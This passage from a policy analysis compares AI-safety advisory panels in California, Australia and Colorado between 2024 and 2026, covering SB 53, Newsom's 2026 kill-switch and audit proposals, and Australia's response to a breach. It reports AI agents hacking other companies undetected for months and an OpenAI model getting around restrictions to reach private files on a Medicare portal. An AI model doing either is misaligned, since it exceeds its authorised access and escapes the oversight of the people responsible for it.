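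The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill, and several other trade bodies opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, wrote that the weakening followed lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and his announcement (Governor of California, 2025) emphasised incident reporting, whistleblower protection and annual recommendations for updating the law.

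| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Safety protocols before training, a risk assessment before release, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Companies should disclose their models' risks and what they do about them | Large developers must publish and follow a framework of their own design, and publish a report with each new model |
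| Outside audits | Compulsory, with auditing standards from a state board | Recommended third-party assessment | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Shutdown capability | Compulsory | Not among the main recommendations | Not required |
| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; members of the public may also report |
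| Whistleblowers | Employees could report breaches to the attorney general or the labour commissioner | Recommended protection | Protects employees who handle critical safety risks, but not contractors; large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Liability | Penalties for harm of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat offences; the attorney general could also seek damages | Not among the main recommendations | Penalties of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own duties, with none for the harm itself |

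### What the year changed

The veto delayed the rule by about a year. Companies kept training and releasing models in the meantime, just as British scientists had kept studying embryos while Parliament hesitated.

SB 53, the law that followed the delay, was weaker than SB 1047 in nearly every respect. SB 1047 would have set requirements for developers to meet before training a model, and it would have banned the release of some models. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish, so a company with low standards can comply by describing them accurately.

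It is harder to show that the changes answered Newsom's objections. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the biggest models, yet SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It also doesn't treat high-risk uses of a model differently from basic ones. The burden on companies did fall, and it probably mattered more to Newsom in 2024 than his message suggests, because the working group never told him that size alone was a good test.

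A late amendment narrowed the bill's definition of a critical safety incident, which mattered the following summer. In July 2025, the definition included any loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or damage to property. By September, loss of control counted only if it killed or injured someone. When AI agents broke into other companies' computer systems in 2026, a break-in that caused no physical injury fell outside that part of the definition. Another part, on models that deceive their developers, may have covered some of the incidents. Newsom evidently thought there was a gap, because he then asked for a definition that would include the break-ins.

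### The "deny and delay" criticism

Two critics, Stein and Harris, compare the working group to the "deny and delay" tactics of industries that resist regulation, and say that it sidelined liability. The committee described SB 53 as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law. Both accounts could be true, since legislators could have faithfully enacted a report meant to weaken the rules, but they imply different things about what would have happened without the panel.

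The delay that critics attribute to the working group came from Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the legislative calendar. Newsom vetoed the bill before the group had done anything, although having experts to announce surely made the veto easier to defend. California's legislature works in two-year sessions, and bills still pending at the end of a session die, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The session that had passed SB 1047 ended in November 2024, so Wiener had to start again. Even without a panel, a new bill would normally not have reached the governor until September 2025, and the working group's 261 days fell within that wait.

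The charge of denial also fits the group poorly. It reported that the dangers had grown since the veto and that the cost of doing nothing could be "extremely high", when a group that wanted to protect the industry could have concluded that the evidence of danger was too thin to justify new rules. Its advice on third-party assessment also gave the committee grounds to write audits into SB 53. Legislators, not the group, removed those audits in September.

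Stein and Harris have a better case on liability. SB 1047's penalties were the part of the bill that would have made a company pay for harm, and Newsom had written in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The working group's main recommendations gave lawmakers no reason to restore those penalties. Under SB 53, the largest single penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer. Still, a stronger report might not have helped much. The group recommended outside assessment, but opponents defeated compulsory audits, and they would presumably have fought liability at least as hard.

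Newsom might well have signed some AI bill in 2025 without the report. He had signed 18 AI laws in the autumn of the veto, according to Ramirez. He had also written that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. In 2025, congressional Republicans were proposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which gave a Democratic governor another reason to sign a bill. He would probably have accepted the earlier version of SB 53, with whistleblower protections and CalCompute.

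The publication and reporting duties are more doubtful. Newsom had vetoed one bill because it lacked empirical analysis, and without a report he could have vetoed the next for the same reason. After June 2025 he had the analysis he had asked for, from people he had chosen, so a second veto on those grounds would have been awkward. The details of SB 53 also suggest the working group had some influence. The provision that lets members of the public report incidents alongside developers closely follows the group's mixed system. The safety reports are weaker evidence, because companies typically published similar reports with each new model before any law required them.

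Much of the dispute depends on which alternative SB 53 is compared with. It was a retreat from SB 1047, but SB 1047 was no longer an option by the time the working group started. In the spring of 2025 the alternative was a short bill about whistleblowers and computing, and the report probably led to more regulation than that bill would have.

Some of the group's members kept working on the subject after it disbanded. Cuéllar and Scott Singer, whom the committee's footnotes name among the report's writers, joined Ziosi (2026) in writing *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53.

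### The order of September 2026

To keep up with the technology, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider every year whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and developers, and to advise the legislature. The alarm of 2026 came before the department's first recommendations, which were due by 1 January 2027.

Earlier in September 2026, Newsom had signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, set up a framework for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, created a state registry of AI auditors and set standards for their independence and integrity. Newsom then went further in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September. He gave the state's Government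 Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, in consultation with national experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The agency had to consider at least four:

- requiring large frontier developers to have independent verification organisations on site in their laboratories, for periodic audits and evaluations
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already had to file
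- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation verifying on an ongoing basis that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

The order did not itself require companies to install a kill switch, as CBS News noted in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. But it put the idea back on the agenda, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the governor as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. By then Newsom was considering a 2028 presidential run, so he also had a political reason to look decisive on a subject Trump had dismissed.

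Four experts advised on the report: Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. Reich, a Stanford professor, had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter and later became the first White House chief digital officer.

Accounts differ on who wrote the recommendations. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California politics, credits the panel of experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency developed the report and consulted the experts, which matches the wording of the order. If the agency did write them, the work was closer to that of a task force of officials than to that of the independent group of 2024, and Aucoin's worry about advice from people who work for the executive applies. Because Newsom had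 named audits and the kill switch in his instructions, their appearance in the report is weak evidence of what four outside experts would have proposed on their own.

### What the 2026 report proposed

Newsom released the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November. Its central proposal is that the state should set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own. Independent verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and run them throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill.

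The authors also suggested that officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer chose who examined them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had described the problem at a state Senate hearing in October. He said auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them.

Under the proposed shutdown power, officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on the Anadolu Agency, describes the limits. An order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift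 the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate every use of the power. The power is a last resort. Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that it is for cases where the developer cannot or will not contain the system.

Another proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, and the state could limit the practice. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that the state could cap the computing power a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. The cap would again rely on a countable measure, but a regulator would have to distinguish the computing power used by AI systems for research from that used by people,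 which may be difficult when both work on the same project.

The report also recommends that companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours rather than 15 days, and that whistleblower protection extend to contractors and former employees. It covers only catastrophic risk, and leaves out discrimination by automated systems, job losses and harm to children, although its co-authors argued that a system of qualified auditors would make these other harms easier to evaluate too.

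### How much had been in the vetoed bill

Much of this had already been in SB 1047, including outside audits, shutdown capability and state auditing standards. The proposed 48-hour deadline for incident reports is far closer to SB 1047's 72 hours than to SB 53's 15 days. CalCompute, which SB 53 had set up on paper, would get money from a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors.

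Other parts were new. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer, while under the 2026 proposal officials would act first and the company would have to go to court. SB 1047's duties also applied whether people or AI systems had done the development work. The four changes Newsom had told the agency to consider did not include the cap on recursive self-improvement or the assignment of auditors, so these are better signs that the experts contributed something of their own, although industry leaders were already publicly calling for slower development before the order.

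SB 1047 might not have prevented the attacks of 2026. In his order, Newsom mentioned agents that had been hacking other companies, sometimes undetected for months. A company with a working kill switch won't use it until it knows something is wrong. Regular audits might have caught some of the behaviour earlier, but that would have depended on the auditors' level of access and whether they were looking for it.

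The 2026 report took less than a quarter as long as the working group's. The working group had to consider what sort of frontier AI regulation California needed, if any, and 91 of its 261 days fell between the draft and the final version, while it collected and used comments. In 2026, Newsom asked about specific amendments to existing laws. The 2026 panel could build on the earlier report and on two years of argument over SB 1047, and the order did not provide for a public draft. The faster process gave companies, critics and the public no formal chance to find mistakes before Newsom presented the proposals as a model for Congress. But the incidents had probably already persuaded him that the risk was real, so he no longer needed nine months of study for that purpose.

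The 61 days did not delay anything either. They fell within a gap in the legislative calendar and ended three weeks before 7 December, the earliest date legislators could introduce new bills unless the governor called a special session.

### After the report

Xavier Becerra, the Democrat elected to succeed Newsom, changed his public position while the report was being prepared. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to the governor's safety guidelines, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By 19 November, Becerra had pledged to move quickly on legislation when he took office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

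He called the report a starting point and promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That list closely follows the report's main headings, so the report probably helped set his agenda, but it may not have changed his mind. Some of a candidate's reasons for avoiding commitments disappear after the election, and he made the pledge in the same week that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI. The list leaves out the cap on recursive self-improvement, which would interfere most directly with what the companies are trying to build.

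Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report move the conversation forward on matters such as independent evaluation. His statement, as CalMatters quotes it, did not endorse the shutdown power or the cap. Cuéllar is apparently the same man who helped lead the working group in 2025. His later job does not prove that he favoured the industry when he advised the state, but it will not reassure people who already thought he did.

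On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he hoped lawmakers would pass it within 30 days, before he left office. If they did not, he expected Becerra's administration to finish the job "five, six months later", he said in KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). But the new legislature was due to meet for only about two hours on 7 December, to organise, and then break until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. Micheli thought a special session in December was unlikely.

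On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He did not name them, but CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentioned a bill by Senator Josh Becker to pace AI development and one by McNerney to establish safety standards and require evaluations. Newsom also planned another executive order to let agencies begin administrative work on laws that had not yet been passed. When a reporter asked whether he was trying to influence his successor, he said he was doing his own job and that there was "no time to waste".

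How much a wait of five or six months matters depends on how fast AI develops. Wiblin, who supports the plan and would go further, thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as the summer of 2027. Limits would then have to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most, and a delay as long as Newsom estimates would use up most of that time. Many researchers expect slower progress, in which case taking a few months to get the details right would be less risky. Wiblin is optimistic about the votes, since Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses and the Assembly speaker has called AI safety a top priority, but he thinks companies might challenge the rules in court.

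Inspections would not start soon even after a quick vote, because the report relies on licensed verification organisations. Under Newsom's September order, the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for these organisations to apply.

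## Australia, 2024 to 2026: from an expert group to a parliamentary inquiry

The Australian government took advice on compulsory AI rules twice in three years. In 2024 an expert group and a Senate committee worked on rules for high-risk AI, and in December 2025 the government published a national plan that left those rules out. In 2026 a committee of both houses of parliament wrote to the prime minister about frontier AI, and four weeks later he promised a law. By early December 2026 neither round of advice had led to a law.

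### The guardrails proposal of 2024

In January 2024 Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, said that Australia would have voluntary guidelines for low-risk AI and mandatory restrictions in high-risk areas. He gave no timetable because he thought "high-risk" would be complicated to define, and he wanted a panel to help define it. On 14 February he named the 12 members of a temporary expert group, including the chief scientist of CSIRO, the national science agency. According to Al Bayan's *أستراليا نحو فرض قيود على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024), he asked them to advise on transparency, testing, accountability and the options for "guardrails" in high-risk settings. The government had thus already accepted mandatory rules in principle, and it needed the experts' advice on what the rules should contain.

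That September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) published a paper proposing mandatory guardrails, gave the public four weeks to comment, and issued a voluntary safety standard for companies to use in the meantime. The paper set out principles for deciding which AI is high-risk and listed ten guardrails. According to *Mandatory Guardrails*, an advocacy group's account of the consultation, the paper also discussed loss of control and accidents involving AI agents. In a press conference that the department published, Husic credited his advisers, saying the proposal was "stronger thanks to their work and their views". Ministers usually thank their advisers, so the remark is weak evidence of what the experts changed.

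The Senate had meanwhile set up its own inquiry in March 2024. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party as chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens as deputy chair. The committee's 222-page final report made 13 recommendations. The first was a new law for high-risk AI across the whole economy, which was the third legislative option in the government's paper. ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft* reports that the committee also wanted the law to name general-purpose models, such as large language models, as high-risk. According to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*, its reasons included the developers' lack of transparency, their market power and what senators called their "disappointing avoidance" of the committee's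 questions. Other recommendations covered workplace safety and payment for creators whose work companies use to train AI.

The committee did not agree on all of this. Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024) notes that two senators from the opposition Coalition dissented, while the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock added their own comments. In *Dissenting report from Senator the Hon James McGrath*, the dissenters, McGrath and Reynolds, called governing AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but wanted rules that would not get in the way of AI's opportunities.

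### What became of the 13 recommendations

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, about a year after the Senate report. It decided to rely on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety, and fund an AI Safety Institute with A$29.8 million over four years. The institute would test frontier models and advise ministers but would "not be a regulator". Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* quotes the government's promise in the plan to "respond to challenges as they arise", which is close to the opposite of writing guardrails in advance.

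The Australian Government (2026) formally replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the report. It grouped the 13 recommendations into themes and described its existing policies under each. It did not say whether it accepted the recommendation for a dedicated AI law, or mention its own guardrails proposal. Yet it did say that it had accepted two recommendations on automated decision-making from the royal commission on Robodebt, a discredited automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The government could therefore answer a recommendation directly when it wanted to, but a duty to give a written reply would not have required it to do so here.

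The committee's main recommendation therefore failed, and it is hard to see what influence its other recommendations had. The government often had another reason for doing what the committee had asked. For example, its planned framework for automated decisions came from the Robodebt inquiry. The committee had also given early advice in an interim report in October 2024, largely on AI in elections. Eighteen months later, the government said it would consider any changes to electoral law after another parliamentary committee had finished its inquiry.

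### The July framework and the Medicare portal

Three months after that reply, the government changed course. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Charlton and Tim Ayres, who had by then taken over Husic's industry portfolio, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*. They expected the standards to become law early in 2027. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and save water. The ministers also promised artists control over the use of their work in training AI. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* considers the move from voluntary to mandatory rules the most significant change. But the ministers mentioned no independent evaluation of frontier models, no incident reporting and no regulator. On 20 July the government added five consumer safety priorities,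 including a legal duty on AI companies to build in safety by design, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

Parliament created the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August. Jo Briskey, a Labor member of the lower house, chaired it, and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam was deputy chair.

In September Australians learned that an OpenAI model had broken into one of their government's websites three months earlier. The site was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the model had got around restrictions to reach a section that held private files. The government learned of the breach only when OpenAI disclosed it, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the company wrote to a generic email address that staff checked once a day.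 The model had not obtained sensitive personal data, and Albanese later called the direct implications minor. Much of the anger was probably about the three months of silence.

Albanese's department then led government agencies in a rapid review of the incident, while the parliamentary committee questioned the companies about it in public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent representatives to Australia for the hearings, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said his company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. After that, OpenAI could hardly lobby against mandatory reporting in principle, although it could still argue about deadlines and definitions.

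### Advice by letter

The committee's full report was due by 30 November, but on 12 October Briskey and Duniam signed a letter of more than six pages to Albanese. They proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). They also wanted the government to immediately review how it protects its own data repositories and to monitor the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons.

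The timing mattered because ministers were already preparing legislation. A minister can add a duty to a bill during drafting by changing the instructions to the drafters, but once she has announced her policy and consulted companies on it, she has to reopen the debate to make the same change. The committee wrote in October, which meant it reached Albanese before he had committed himself publicly on frontier AI safety.

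A short letter also made agreement easier. Briskey told reporters that some members disagreed with the overall approach but the committee had reached consensus on the letter. Pocock, who had also sat on the 2024 Senate committee, later dissented from the final report, partly over copyright. If the committee had waited to settle every subject, it might have had no united advice to give in time.

The drawback of this speed was that the committee advised before it had heard all the evidence. Public hearings were still under way in Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne that week. Pocock also revealed that a senior adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy of the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the notes, which included several suggestions and the word "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter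 vetted* (2026). Pocock said the recommendations had been "pre-vetted", and he was concerned that the committee's work was serving a political purpose. Briskey and Duniam insisted that they were working independently.

The notes may have had little effect on the text. AAP did not report whether the committee changed anything as a result, and Pocock also complained that the chair had no time to consider changes. But Albanese's office at least knew what the committee was about to recommend and could have objected to anything it found awkward.

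### The letter, the announcement and the final report

On 10 November Albanese and three other ministers announced six obligations for frontier AI companies. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
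- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman, an Australian law firm, matched all six to recommendations in the committee's letter. The details match less closely, as a comparison with the final report also shows.

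| Subject | Letter, 12 October | Announcement, 10 November | Final report, due 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Experts placed inside leading companies | Companies must allow it, with no mention of placing evaluators inside them | Embedded evaluators with "employee-like access"; companies training abroad could comply through the network of AI safety institutes |
| Incident reporting | Prompt reports, with clear deadlines | Rapid notification, with no deadline yet | Clear deadlines |
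| Limits on using a company's reports against it | Expand existing protections | Not mentioned, though the rapid review proposed exploring them | Extend protections to information companies must give certain authorities; regulators could still investigate independently |
| Early access to new models | For the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, if companies train models in Australia | Not among the six obligations | For Australian agencies, if companies train models in Australia |
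| Copyright | Review the rules so that creators keep control and receive payment | Not mentioned | A payment mechanism with strong penalties, and transparency about training data |
| Data centres | National standards, with some computing capacity reserved for security and research | Not among the six obligations; covered by the July framework | Licences for large facilities; consider reserving capacity for public uses |
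| Parliamentary oversight | A continuing inquiry that can review new rules quickly | Not among the six obligations | A standing committee on AI |

The final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, contained 46 recommendations. It came too late to influence the announcement, but it could still affect the drafting of the bill, where its extra detail on evaluators and incident reports would be most useful. In other areas the committee gave ministers less detail. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* criticises the committee for asking the government to consider sharing the gains from AI without recommending a concrete way to do it. The academy wants a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators to pay for public computing.

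Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* from a committee inquiry in 2025 had also already called for a standing committee, in the form of a permanent joint committee on AI and emerging technologies. A select committee normally ends with its inquiry, so without a successor its members would have no formal role in checking whether the promised law resembled their advice.

### Whether the committee caused the decision

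Albanese had decided to legislate on AI before the committee existed. It is less clear whether he had also decided to regulate frontier models. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing ABC News, says the government had previously aimed to introduce legislation on data centres and frontier models by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. However, Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, written in July, said the bill would be introduced in early 2027. Both accounts say the plan predated the letter.

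The committee does not seem to have brought the law forward. On 10 November Albanese said the government was already writing AI legislation that would include the new regulator (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, further details were expected by the end of the year and a bill in 2027, which is no faster than the July timetable. The committee did not delay anything either. The government announced its policy 20 days before the final report was due, and companies kept developing AI throughout.

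The letter may have had more influence on the content. Between July and November the government added independent evaluation, incident reporting and published safety frameworks, all of which the committee had recommended. But the Medicare incident is a simpler explanation for the reporting duty. The government found out about that break-in three months late, which gave it a reason to require reporting without the committee's advice. Its own rapid review also recommended considering mandatory reporting with deadlines.

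Independent evaluation is more likely to reflect the committee's influence, because the main recommendations reported from the rapid review concern incident reports and criminal law. But the idea was already circulating widely, and Newsom had included it in his order to California officials more than three weeks before the letter. The announcement omits the committee's most specific proposals, which were embedded evaluators and early access for the Signals Directorate. If the bill includes them, the case for the committee's influence will be stronger.

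The regulator, the biggest institutional change in the announcement, may have originated outside the letter. Neither Xinhua nor Piper Alderman lists one among the letter's recommendations.

The rapid review may also deserve much of the credit. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations on the day it released them, but several were only for agencies to "consider" or "explore" measures, including a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Accepting these commits the government to very little. The officials were also advising the prime minister they worked for, and he has not published their full report, apparently for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the officials or the committee proposed a measure first, or whether ministers had already chosen it.

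Without the committee, there would probably still have been a bill in 2027, and after September it would probably have included incident reporting, though perhaps with less on outside evaluation. The committee's clearest contribution was political, because Duniam's signature let Albanese present his policy as something a senior opposition member had recommended and made it harder for the Coalition to attack the six obligations in principle. The Coalition may still vote against the bill, whose details nobody has seen.

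### Why the advice went further in 2026

The content of the advice had changed less than the response to it. In 2024 the Senate committee had already wanted developers of general-purpose models to meet higher standards of testing, transparency and accountability. A government that wanted to regulate frontier AI could have used the committee's report as a basis.

The expert group and the Senate committee had no Australian incident to point to. They warned that loss of control might happen, and in 2025 a government could answer by promising to monitor the technology. After the Medicare breach, that answer was much harder to give, even though the damage was small. Albanese was also considering wider public opinion. In November he cited the American midterm elections as evidence that AI companies need "social licence", or public acceptance, and said he had recognised this in July.

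Who sat on each body probably mattered less than whether the parties agreed. The expert group had more technical knowledge than either committee of politicians, but its specialists could not deliver votes. The Senate committee could have helped with votes, and its chair came from the governing party. But its deputy chair was a Green and the Coalition senators dissented, so a government using its report would have faced an argument with the main opposition. In 2026 the deputy chair came from that opposition and signed the letter. The greater alarm may have helped the parties agree, so alarm and party agreement should not be treated as entirely separate causes.

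The government favoured mandatory rules in 2024, when it published the guardrails paper, and again in July 2026. Between those dates, Australia held a federal election, the industry minister changed, and the government produced a plan built on existing law. Ministers who support a panel's proposals when it reports may therefore no longer support them a year later.

For the same reason, it is too early to call 2026 a success. In September 2024, Australia also had a minister promising protections, a proposal open for consultation and a parliamentary committee that would soon endorse a new law. The guardrails paper was in some ways more developed than the November 2026 announcement, which included no draft legislation.

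### What remains unlegislated

None of the six obligations is law, and the regulator does not exist. The government has not said when the obligations would begin or how it would define a frontier AI company. The definition could use a threshold for computing power, capability or revenue, and each would cover a different set of companies. Ministers also have to decide what counts as a serious risk or a reportable incident, how many hours or days "rapidly" means, and whether penalties would apply to directors personally.

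It is unclear who would evaluate the models. Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute would assess them, while the committee wanted evaluators embedded in the companies. The changes to criminal law and the protections for companies that report incidents are still under study. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had not opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

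The government has ruled out a copyright exception that would let companies mine protected works for training, but it has not legislated a way to pay creators. Pocock wants no changes to copyright law for three years while the authorities enforce the existing protections. The committee's majority wants a payment mechanism and suggested requiring companies that train models in Australia to negotiate deals with rights holders they can readily identify.

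A related duty, which did not come from the new committee, takes effect on 10 December 2026. A 2024 privacy law requires organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests.

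## Colorado, 2024 to 2026: a task force and a postponed law

Colorado's dispute was about AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, not about frontier models. It is still a useful comparison because the legislature had already passed a law when the state's panel first met, so the law would take effect, at least in theory, even if the panel achieved nothing. California's working group had started from a vetoed bill, and Australia's expert group from a minister's promise.

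### The 2024 act

Legislators passed Senate Bill 24-205 on 8 May 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), divides the duties between developers, who make high-risk AI systems, and deployers, such as the employers and lenders who use them. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, roughly unlawful differences in treatment or outcome by race, age, disability and similar traits. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact, review it every year and tell people when it was a substantial factor in a decision about them. Anyone the system turned down could correct wrong data and appeal to a human, if that was technically feasible.

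Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations". He objected that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", whereas laws normally prohibit discriminatory conduct, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). He also feared that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation. TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reports that Polis's administration was among those who had wanted a task force instead of the law, but the sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, went ahead with the bill. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

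Polis found the bill acceptable because it would not take effect until 1 February 2026. He told reporters that this left "ample time" for improvements, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). MultiState (2024), which tracks state legislation, counted two legislative sessions before that date. But the second would open on 14 January 2026, only 18 days before the law took effect, so in practice legislators had one session to improve it.

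### A panel of interested parties

In June 2024 Polis approved the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), which turned an existing task force on facial recognition into an Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force of 26 members. Rodriguez chaired it. Four members were legislators, and two represented the attorney general and the state's chief information officer. The act reserved most of the other seats for particular interests, including unions, civil liberties and disability groups, developers, deployers, small businesses, schools and the police. Cambridge's city manager, by contrast, had tried to keep rival camps like these off his board in 1976.

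The task force had to meet at least five times and report by 1 February 2025. The act set no consequence if the members failed to agree.

The task force met six times, starting on 29 August 2024. The first meeting covered procedure, and the next four were spent on presentations from companies such as Amazon and Google, public interest groups and state agencies. The published agenda lists a discussion of recommendations only for the last meeting, on 31 January, the day before the report was due. Members may well have bargained in private.

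The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes to the 2024 act by how close the parties were to agreement:

- **Apparent consensus.** There were a handful of relatively minor changes, which the report does not name.
- **Agreement on the problem but not the solution.** Examples were which decisions the law should cover and when companies should assess their systems.
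- **Changes that depended on each other.** For example, the parties might accept a new definition of algorithmic discrimination only after settling what companies had to do to prevent it.
- **Firm disagreement.** The task force gave seven examples, including the duty of care and the right to appeal, and said it could make no substantive recommendation on them.

The task force's main advice was to continue the talks. The legislature had also asked for ways to measure discrimination and for advice on facial recognition, but the report contains neither. There would be no more hearings, but Rodriguez assured members that the legislature would eventually amend the law, according to Byte Back (2025).

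### The failed revisions and the new dates

Rodriguez introduced his revision, Senate Bill 25-318, on 28 April 2025, twelve weeks after the report. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care (McDermott Will & Emery, *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, 2025). Few of the parties involved supported it, and a Senate committee killed it at his request on 5 May. At the hearing, Brittany Morris Saunders, head of the Colorado Technology Association and a former task force member, pleaded for a later start date (KUNC, *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed*, 2025). A group of politicians including US Senator Michael Bennet asked the legislature in a letter to wait until January 2027 (quoted in Kiowa County Press, 2025).

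Two competing bills also failed in a special session in August because of disputes about liability. One proposal would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so that an injured person could recover everything from either of them, whatever its share of the blame. A committee voted three to two against a bill by Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican who had served on the task force, to repeal the act's requirements. Legislators changed only the start date, to 30 June 2026 (Argento and Gordon, 2026).

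In October Polis formed a new working group of business, education and consumer advocates, which met in private. On 17 March 2026 he announced that it had agreed unanimously on a replacement for the act. The group met more often once the 2026 session began, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). At least one person, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, served on both panels.

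The legislature passed the resulting bill in eight days. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Rodriguez introduced it on 1 May, the Senate passed it by 34 to 1, and the House passed it by 57 to 6 on 9 May. Polis signed it on 14 May.

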